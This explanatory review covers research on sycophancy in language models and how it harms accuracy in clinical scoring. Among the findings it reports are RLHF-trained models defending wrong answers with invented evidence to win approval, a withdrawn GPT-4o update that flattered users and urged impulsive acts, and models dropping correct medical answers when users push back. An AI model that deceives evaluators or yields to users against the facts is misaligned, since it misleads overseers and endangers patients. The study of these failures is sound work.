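A response can win approval by looking right, even if it agrees with no one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on reading questions and programming problems, then asked people with little time to judge the results. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against a long passage. They accepted 41% of wrong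 answers from the models before training and 65% after it. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. A supervisor who skims a model's explanation of a depression score is in much the same position.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

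The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

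A modest change in the mix of rewards can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, agreement scores 0.3 lower than correction under the main reward and 0.9 higher under the thumbs data. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the total, agreement scores 0.06 lower overall. At 30%, it scores 0.06 higher. The real figures are unknown because OpenAI published neither how it weighted the rewards nor any measurement of the change. It called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can check which change caused the problem. The explanation does fit the conjecture about raters, because a thumbs-up comes from the same person who wrote the message.

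The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, but later called that decision wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy.

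### Does preference training start it?

The formula can only strengthen agreement that the model already produces some of the time. A large part of the sycophancy in a finished model could therefore come from earlier training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that it does. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three existing tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions when it faces false rebuttals of increasing force. The opinion test measures how often the model sides with a view that the user has stated, and a neutral model would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar habits in personal advice.

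| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
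| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four involved Olmo 3, so the effect seems to depend on how the developer did the training. Olmo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage of training, after preference training.

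Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activated the same internal pattern as sycophantic answers. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were used for instruction tuning. But much of that data was generated by commercial models that had already been through preference training, so some of the approval-seeking seen at the instruction stage may have started in another company's preference training.

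### Gap, push and flip

A model can change its answer because the user's opinion strongly affects it, or because it gave its original answer only slightly more probability than another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure these two causes separately, using multiple-choice questions and the probability the model assigns to each option.

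The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the model's own answer to the probability of the suggested one. The push is how much the gap shrinks when the user suggests an answer. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most likely.

Suppose the model gives a sadness score of 4 a probability of 70% and a score of 2 a probability of 10%. The gap is ln(7), or 1.95. After the user says "I think the answer is 2", the probabilities are 45% and 35%, and the gap is 0.25. The push was 1.70, but the answer is still 4. The same push has a different result when the model starts out less sure:

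| Probability of 4 and of 2 at the start | Gap before | Gap after a push of 1.70 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.51 | −1.19 | Flips to 2 |
| 70% and 10% | 1.95 | 0.25 | Stays at 4 |
| 97% and 1% | 4.57 | 2.87 | Stays at 4 |

Anyone counting only flips would call the third model more independent than the first, though the user's remark moved both equally.

Yao and colleagues ran 13 versions of models from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Later training made the typical lead of a model's own answer two to twenty times as wide, without a matching gain in accuracy. A wide lead makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base versions when the claim came with the question, even where the push from the claim was no smaller.

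The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons, repeated across model families and datasets, the base and released versions gave more weight to the same source 196 times out of 200. But part of a source's effect on the answer has nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

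When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Replies that named an alternative changed more answers. "I think the answer is X" changed 61–100% of correct answers when it came as a reply, compared with 12–52% when it came with the question. Qwen2.5 was the exception among the released models, giving way on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

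The tendency to give in appears after base training, but preference training does not necessarily add it. In Tülu 3, it was greatest after instruction tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, it grew at every stage.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

Base models gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time on SycEval, whereas Yao and colleagues found that they mostly keep their answers when a user objects. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Tülu 3 was made, so their results for it can be compared directly. It gave up 59% of its correct answers on SycEval. In the other study, it gave up at most about 20% when the user only objected, but about half when the user named another answer. SycEval's rebuttals also give reasons and citations. Most of the difference between the two results for this model may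 therefore come from what the user said.

How the studies collected answers probably matters too. Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and used another model to judge the result, while Yao and colleagues counted only replies that gave an option letter. A base model that solves a mathematical problem once may get it wrong on the second attempt whatever the user says, and a judge would count that as giving in. A neutral second request, such as Yao and colleagues' "Please give your final answer," helps to distinguish these errors from giving in. The opinion test, which puts the user's view in the question, raises no such conflict. Base models agreed with the user about 72% of the time on this test, which fits the finding that they already defer to claims in a prompt.

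Studies also disagree about the size of preference training's effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, using 11 challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Preference training raised Olmo 3's rate of giving in from 12% to 32%, but the rise on SycEval was only 3.3 points, so a tester who used only SycEval would have thought the change trivial. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly in both studies.

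### Preference data that looks harmless

Olmo 3's increase did not come from examples of a model giving in. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of the model's preference pairs had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 pairs, and none of these showed a model abandoning a right answer to please someone.

The more likely source is the models that wrote the responses. For about half the pairs, the developers used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write the preferred response and the 0.6-billion-parameter version to write the rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Its responses in the training data were ordinary answers to ordinary requests, but still typical of a more sycophantic model.

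Rearranging the formula for the trained model shows how such a trait could pass to the student:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant

Direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, relies on this relation. Suppose one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one. The reward that best fits these choices is high for any text the first model is more likely to write than the second. Training on this reward moves the model being trained towards the first model's habits, including those that never appear in the data.

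Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels. After training on the original pairs from these two models, the student gave in 35% of the time. When the smaller model's responses were labelled as preferred instead, the rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 12% before training. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were usually both more capable and more sycophantic, so differences in ability may account for some of this relationship. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. A developer could therefore check the preference data for flattery, find none, and still train a more sycophantic model.

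Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the pressure to please either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an automatic judge whose marking criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The researchers chose these values as likely to favour agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played the same values down.

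### From small open models to commercial ones

Open models are the only ones that outsiders can test at each stage of training and retrain with different teachers. Experiments on these models show convincingly that preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, and that instruction tuning alone can leave a model prone to giving in. These findings rule out any general claim that one stage is the cause of sycophancy.

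These studies cannot establish how often a commercial model tries to please its users. The stage-by-stage studies rely mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested had at most 7 billion. Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found a similar effect, but they scored only a single answer letter and did not test models that reason at length before answering. Commercial developers also train on feedback from their own users, with weights they keep private, as the GPT-4o case shows.

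None of these experiments asked a model to rate a patient or score an essay. Errors in those tasks are harder to prove, and experts may disagree. If a supplier says it used no human ratings, or removed flattering examples from its training data, that is weak evidence that the model will keep a correct score when a clinician objects.

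## What pleasing the user costs in accuracy

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much accuracy a model loses by being agreeable. Some train a model to be more pleasing and count the extra errors, while others pressure a model that is already trained and count the correct answers it abandons. In either case, the remedy depends on whether the model has lost the relevant knowledge or still has it but leaves it out of its answers.

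### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026) trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and GPT-4o.

For training data, the researchers chose 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection, spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer, less formal tone, with more empathy and validation, but without changing the meaning or the facts, and compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The researchers then trained each model with supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, and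 tested it after two passes through the data. By then its warmth had almost stopped rising, according to an automatic measure that they checked against human ratings.

The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The 500 medical questions came from MedQA and were reworded as a relative might ask them, so that an exam question about a 15-year-old boy became one about "my brother". The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

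The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added remarks to the same questions, such as the user saying they felt down or believed a wrong answer.

| What the message contained | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
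|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. Ibrahim and colleagues report an overall drop in accuracy of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the harder conditions and the worst-affected models. The average for a plain question is a fairer figure for ordinary use.

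About 7 of the 11 points of accuracy lost in the false-belief condition were also lost when the user expressed no belief. Sycophancy can therefore explain only about 4 points, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy in conversation. Testing with neutral requests would detect this general loss, provided the model answered in the form it will use in practice.

The sadness result is harder to apply to clinical rating, because the sad remarks in a depression interview transcript come from the patient, while the user may write neutrally. Nobody has shown that sadness in a transcript has the same effect as sadness in the user's own messages.

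Standard tests showed very little of the loss in accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm replies were also shorter, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after controlling for length. Four of the five models therefore probably kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. This evidence is indirect, since MMLU asks different questions from MedQA and offers answers to choose from. A better check would be to ask the warm models the same medical questions with and without answer choices.

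Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of comparisons. Warmth, or something that came with it in the rewritten replies, probably caused the warm models' extra errors.

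### What follows for claims about user feedback

In the warm training, the models learned only to imitate GPT-4o's warmer replies, without user ratings, comparisons or a reward model. A developer can therefore lower a model's accuracy by changing its tone, so a supplier's assurance that it does not train on user feedback does not rule out this risk.

For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how much harm user feedback does. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew as an example of the same trade-off in a released product. But OpenAI's explanation involved thumbs-up ratings and a weakened main reward, and the experiment included neither, so the similar outcomes may have different causes.

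The experiment does not rule out preference training as a cause either, because GPT-4o, which wrote the warm replies, had been trained that way. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest a simpler cause, the many human conversations in which kindness and honesty conflict.

Telling a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. The researchers put their warmth instructions into the system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) of three models. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but when the user's message contained a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama. An organisation that tells its scoring tool to be supportive should therefore test the tool again.

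### Requests that contradict what the model knows

Users can also get false information by asking for something that makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol (acetaminophen). They asked five models for a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead, even though the two are the same drug. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier work, so each had the knowledge to spot the mistake.

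GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrote the letter all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B wrote it 47 times. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but still wrote it 29 times.

Better prompts greatly reduced this problem in the stronger models. When told they could refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down over 60% of the requests, though the Llama models changed little. When the prompt also told the models to recall how the brand and generic names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini 31. Llama 3 8B mostly began to refuse without saying what was wrong, possibly because the prompt suggested that a refusal was expected. Chen and colleagues point out that such reminders do not scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact the model will need.

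The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals, then asked for the same kind of letter about cancer drugs absent from the training examples. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. Llama's rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. The models also refused more often when requests outside medicine relied on a false contrast, such as between a writer and their pseudonym.

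Scores on ten general and medical tests barely changed, but those tests are a poor measure of whether a model now refuses too readily. To test this, the researchers wrote 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug recalls. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini met 15 of them and the fine-tuned Llama met 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance, which seems generous given that the models refused a quarter and two-fifths of legitimate requests, respectively. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but they are enough to show that a fix needs testing on requests the model should accept.

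These are also older models, and writing a misleading letter on request is quite different from misjudging a patient. The experiment is still useful here because it rules out a lack of knowledge as the explanation.

### Conformity in a psychiatric judgement

*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* reports an experiment closer to clinical rating. In September 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o three picture tasks, each with three possible answers. It had to find the circle most like a target, identify a brain tumour on a scan, and decide whether a child's drawing of a house indicated depression, ADHD or typical development. The researchers treated the tasks as having high, intermediate and low diagnostic certainty, respectively. Before some trials, GPT-4o read answers from five supposed peers, which were either all wrong or a mixture of right and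 wrong. The method comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s.

| Task | Correct with no peers | Correct with mixed peers | Correct with peers all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Brain tumour | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Accuracy on the drawing task collapsed to below the roughly three correct answers in ten that guessing among three options would have produced. The evidence is thin for the researchers' conclusion that conformity rises steadily as certainty falls. When all the peers were wrong, GPT-4o's results on the circles and the tumours differed by only one trial, and with mixed peers it did better on the tumours. The tasks also differed in more than certainty, since the supposed peers were ordinary participants for the circles, doctors for the scan and psychiatrists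 for the drawing.

Expert consensus determined the correct answer for the drawing, as it did for the other tasks, and a house drawing is weak evidence of depression. If five psychiatrists disagree with a model's reading of such a drawing, some deference to them is reasonable. A model makes a clearer mistake when it sides with an incorrect majority in a case with a firm reference standard. The pressure also came from invented colleagues, so the result is more relevant to a tool that reads earlier clinicians' notes than to one whose user objects.

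### Tests of newer models

The free versions of the main chat assistants still give in to patients who insist on a diagnosis, though much less than some open models do. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. Each model read a patient's account and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted on a particular diagnosis over three messages without adding any symptoms.

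When a patient suggested a wrong diagnosis, the models moved it to the top of their lists in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the right one, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 10.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 15.7%. The researchers also invented diseases with names such as Avernex syndrome. Claude never adopted one, Luna did in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter open model from Google, did in half.

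Counting only the times a model agrees with the patient misses many of its changes in diagnosis. In conversations about plausible alternatives, Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time, and about 26% of the time it switched to one that the patient had not suggested. The models changed their diagnosis more often for a patient who only expressed doubt than for most patients who named a disease. In the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, however, Yao and colleagues found that naming an alternative had the stronger effect. The difference may arise because a model that can list any diagnosis has more alternatives to switch to after a vague objection.

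These percentages do not directly measure lost accuracy. A model that replaces one wrong diagnosis with another is no less accurate, and about three-fifths of the cases came from a collection on which even o3, a strong OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, diagnoses correctly only about half the time.

Medical fine-tuning seemed to help. MedGemma, which shares a base model with Gemma 3, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about plausible alternatives, compared with 79.2% for Gemma 3. MedGemma still adopted an invented disease about a quarter of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a model that changes its diagnosis less often may still be wrong, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that medical training often adds little accuracy.

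### When the right answer is in the prompt

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models give in to users' false claims because they lack the facts. It used 500 medical questions with answers from US government health websites, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. In half the trials, the system prompt contained the verified answer. The user made the false claim either along with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The study ran 1.2 million trials across five open models.

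| When the false claim came | Gave in without the verified answer | Gave in with it |
|---|---|---|
| With the question | 3.73% | 1.34% |
| After a correct answer | 7.80% | 6.30% |

When the claim came with the question, putting the verified answer in the model's instructions prevented almost two-thirds of the failures, so many of them were probably due to missing knowledge. When the claim came after the model had answered correctly, the verified answer prevented only about a fifth. That comparison somewhat understates its effect, because the verified answer also helped models answer the opening question correctly on subjects they knew less well. After the researchers adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in after a correct answer were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer as with it. Even so, a lack of information cannot explain why a model gives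 up a correct answer that is also in its instructions.

The rates are far below those for the patient conversations. Ping and colleagues used questions with a single verifiable answer, made one challenge instead of three, and counted a change of answer only if the first answer was correct. Rates varied widely between models, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GPT-OSS also marked all the answers, including its own, though its marking agreed well with human judges. Models did worst on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, with a rate of 16.6% overall and 13.7% when the verified answer was in the prompt. Plečko and colleagues found that models perform poorly on such figures even when unchallenged.

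A model that reasons at length can use the extra text to justify a user's mistake instead of correcting it. According to Ping and colleagues, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can rationalise a wrong suggestion when the user appeals to authority. Niculescu (2026), in the opinion article *When the market asks no price*, adds that the reasoning models in that study scored higher on ordinary tests but gave in more readily. Someone who chooses a model by its exam score could therefore end up with one that is more easily swayed.

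Reasoning does not always have this effect. Of the models Ping and colleagues tested, the two that gave in least, GPT-OSS and the thinking version of Qwen3, reason before answering, but so does the one that gave in most. They sorted the sentences in some 236,000 reasoning texts by topic. After a challenge, models gave in less than 2% of the time when they spent few sentences re-examining their own answer, and about 77% of the time when such sentences made up more than 40% of the text. This does not show that re-examining an answer causes a model to give in. A model already inclined to give in may write more about its earlier answer, and the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

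Niculescu also describes work by Shiromani and colleagues, who found that models' internal activity represented the correct answer even when the reply agreed with the user. That would fit the results with the verified answer, but the evidence is weak because Niculescu's opinion article summarizes the work in only one sentence.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

The cold models did not lose accuracy, so training on style need not reduce it. This does not establish that a model can be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would work.

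Resistance to wrong suggestions is easier to separate from general ability. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore a user's stated preference. They saved a model's reply to a question with no opinion attached, then added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong answer and trained the model to give the saved reply. This meant nobody had to write new training answers. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

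| Model | Avoided the suggestion, before | After | MMLU accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The four Gemma models became 10 to 13 points more resistant and lost no accuracy. Gemini, Google's commercial model, gained less resistance and may have lost about a point of accuracy. A variant that trains the model's internal activity to match, instead of its words, worked about as well.

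The choice of training answers mattered greatly. When the researchers used saved answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and its resistance also fell. Direct preference optimization on Gemini's own answers, with the reply to the plain question as the preferred one, kept accuracy near 90% but cut resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%. A remedy for sycophancy can therefore reduce either accuracy or resistance, and a supplier that claims to have applied one should be able to report both.

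Consistency training teaches a model to give the answer it would have given without the remark, so it does not correct scores that were already wrong. The test used only wrong suggestions, made in the same message as a multiple-choice question. It does not show whether the trained models would accept a clinician's valid correction or keep an earlier answer when a user objects to it. The refusals in the drug experiment suggest that training against one kind of error can produce the opposite one.

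An organisation that writes its own requests to the model can get part of the benefit without any training by leaving the user's opinion out of them. A scoring tool can send the transcript and the scale to the model before the clinician enters a rating, then store the model's score. If the clinician later disputes the score and the model changes it, the original is still available for comparison.

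## Setting up the scoring task

Leaving the user's opinion out of the request is one of several choices that affect a model's scores. The tester must also decide what the model scores, what it reads, how the prompt explains the scale, whether to ask for separate scores or a total, and how to count unusable replies. The depression study by Kebe and colleagues is the main example here because its models scored each interview once symptom by symptom and once for the total.

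### What the score stands for

A prompt that asks a model to rate someone's depression should specify whose rating to match, because clinicians and patients can disagree. Kebe and colleagues asked for the score that the practitioner would probably give. For a single PTSD score, Kaliosis and colleagues asked for an estimate of the participant's own checklist total. The judgement named in the prompt should be the one used as the reference standard. Otherwise, a model can lose accuracy by following the prompt.

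The wording of a prompt can also rule out the correct answer. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose 106 case vignettes from a psychiatric casebook. They told the models that each patient had one or more psychiatric diagnoses. One patient had none, but every model gave that patient at least one. Many people who are screened will be healthy, so a screening prompt has to allow for "no disorder".

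### What the model reads

For the symptom scores, Kebe and colleagues used another language model to find the questions and answers about each symptom, and gave the scoring model only that passage. This removes irrelevant material but can lose evidence. If a patient mentions lying awake until four while answering a question about appetite, the passage used to score sleep may omit the remark. A tester should compare a sample of the passages with the full transcripts before relying on this step.

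Vignettes avoid this problem because their writers have already selected the relevant facts, so a good result on vignettes is weak evidence that a model can find those facts in a rambling interview. Vignettes are common in research. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026), a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, of which 13 used vignettes or other simulated cases, 14 used existing records and only two followed patients forward in time.

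### Definitions, anchors and background

An anchor is a description of what a particular score means, such as the MADRS wording for a 4. Kebe and colleagues tested these descriptions and scored examples separately on one model, Qwen 3 Next, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, descriptions alone cut the average error per symptom from 1.15 points to 0.94, and examples alone cut it to 0.98. With reasoning, descriptions alone cut the error from 0.97 to 0.90, while examples alone made no real difference. Descriptions also take less work to provide, since each example needs an interview passage that someone has already rated and explained.

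Kaliosis and colleagues tested other additions with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 instruct model. They asked either for the PTSD total directly or for scores on four groups of symptoms (subscales), which they then combined. These are the results without worked examples:

| Added to the prompt | Direct total: correlation | Direct total: error | Subscales: correlation | Subscales: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
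| Nothing | 0.443 | 11.02 | 0.407 | 13.91 |
| Definitions of the four subscales | 0.463 | 10.03 | 0.426 | 10.95 |
| Study context | 0.470 | 9.66 | 0.402 | 12.10 |
| The 17 checklist items | 0.452 | 10.35 | 0.416 | 12.00 |
| Usual distribution of scores | 0.452 | 7.80 | 0.407 | 9.62 |
| The interview questions | 0.412 | 12.34 | 0.417 | 16.77 |
| A request for evidence | 0.467 | 10.39 | 0.412 | 13.37 |

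Definitions helped both methods. The study context consisted of a statement that the interviews were about life after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a request for the severity of PTSD related to them. Adding this context improved both measures for the direct total, but only the error for the subscales.

Information about the distribution had the largest effect on error. The model was told that most people score between 17 and 30, fewer between 30 and 50, and very few above 50. This cut the direct total's error by more than three points but hardly changed the correlation, so it mostly corrected how the model used the scale, much as rescaling does. It carries the same risk as rescaling in a clinic whose patients differ from the group described.

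Longer prompts did not always improve accuracy. Listing the interview questions made the direct total less accurate, and so did combining the questions with the definitions and a request for evidence (a correlation of 0.413 and an error of 12.29). The best of many prompts will also look good partly by luck, so a tester should choose the prompt using one set of cases and measure its accuracy on another.

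Asking a model for evidence gives reviewers something to check. Three graduate students examined 359 claims from the Llama model's explanations of 50 PTSD interviews. By majority vote, they judged that the transcript supported 95% of the claims, but that the model had drawn the wrong inference in 11%. They agreed little better than chance on whether the model had over- or underestimated severity. Reviewers can therefore use the cited evidence to catch an invented symptom more easily than to catch a slightly inflated score.

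### Ten item scores or one total

The MADRS total is the sum of the scores for ten symptoms, or items. A tool can request each item score separately and add up the ten scores, or send the whole interview once and ask for a total between 0 and 60. All 25 models in the MADRS study had a smaller average error on the total when the researchers added up separate item scores. For Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, which had the smallest average error on the items, the average error on the total fell from 5.53 to 3.80 points.

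That model was off by an average of 0.74 points per item. If all ten errors pointed the same way, the total would be off by 7.4. But when a model scores sadness one point too high and sleep one point too low, the errors cancel and the total is still right. If the errors were unrelated and just as likely to be high as low, the expected error on the total would grow with the square root of the number of items:

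0.74 × √10 ≈ 2.3 points

The actual figure of 3.80 is between 2.3 and 7.4, so some errors cancelled out and others went in the same direction. If the errors average zero and have a similar, bell-shaped spread on every item, a correlation of about 0.18 between the errors on any two items would produce this figure. The model may have misjudged some patients in the same direction on several symptoms, or scored slightly too high or too low overall.

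When errors on individual items cancel out, only the total score becomes more accurate. A model that scores suicidal thoughts two points too low and appetite two points too high gets the total right, but a clinician could miss a patient in danger. Anyone who will act on individual symptoms needs to check the error on each one.

The comparison also changed more than the number of requests:

| | Request for one item | Request for the total |
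|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The passage about that symptom | The whole interview |
| Scale | A definition and a description of each score | The names of the ten items and four severity bands |
| Worked examples | Seven, one for each score | Three, with totals of 4, 25 and 51 |

Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions or a shorter text. A fairer test would include the full scale in the prompt that asks for a total score, and would also try the prompts for individual items with the whole interview.

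Separate scores matter less when the only question is whether a patient reaches a cut-off. Kebe and colleagues checked how well each method identified patients with a total of 20 or more, the boundary between mild and moderate depression. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of those patients that the model identified with the share of its positive results that were correct (1 is perfect). For Qwen 3 Next without reasoning, adding up items cut the error on the total from 8.88 to 4.30 but raised F1 only from 0.87 to 0.88. Most of the extra error must have left patients on the same side of the cut-off. One request may be enough for a service that only needs this yes-or-no answer.

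### When a direct total does better

In the PTSD results above, asking directly for the total gave a smaller error in all seven rows and a higher correlation in six. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that splitting the task added noise. The average correlation among the model's four subscale scores was 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the participants' own scores. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated errors should partly cancel in a sum of four scores, though less than in a sum of ten. Some of the correlation among the participants' scores may come from halo, the influence of one overall impression on separate answers.

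The difference more likely comes from the interviews. A MADRS interviewer asks about every symptom, so each item has its own evidence. The World Trade Center responders answered broad questions, such as how their family was and what the worst events of the past five years had been. Someone with severe PTSD might never mention avoiding reminders of the attacks. The model would then have little basis for an avoidance score, but it could still estimate a total score from the rest of the interview.

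The scoring format probably contributed too. The model gave all four subscale scores in one reply, so it never scored one group of symptoms at a time. Each score ran from 0 to 4, so their sum has only 17 possible values, compared with 69 for a direct total between 17 and 85. After rescaling, the two methods had almost the same error with no additions to the prompt (8.37 for the direct total and 8.50 for the subscales), so most of the original gap in error came from how the model used the scale. The direct total still had the higher correlation.

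Having the model score each item separately is the better starting point when the interview covers each item and the scale has clear anchors. For free-form speech or writing, asking for a total score directly is worth trying. The tester can run both methods on the same sample of rated cases, with the same transcript and scale descriptions in both prompts for each case.

### Diagnosis by open question or decision tree

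A model can also reach a diagnosis by answering one open question or a series of smaller ones. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on vignettes from the casebook for DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The model either read the case and listed its diagnoses, or followed decision trees adapted from the manual's handbook of differential diagnosis.

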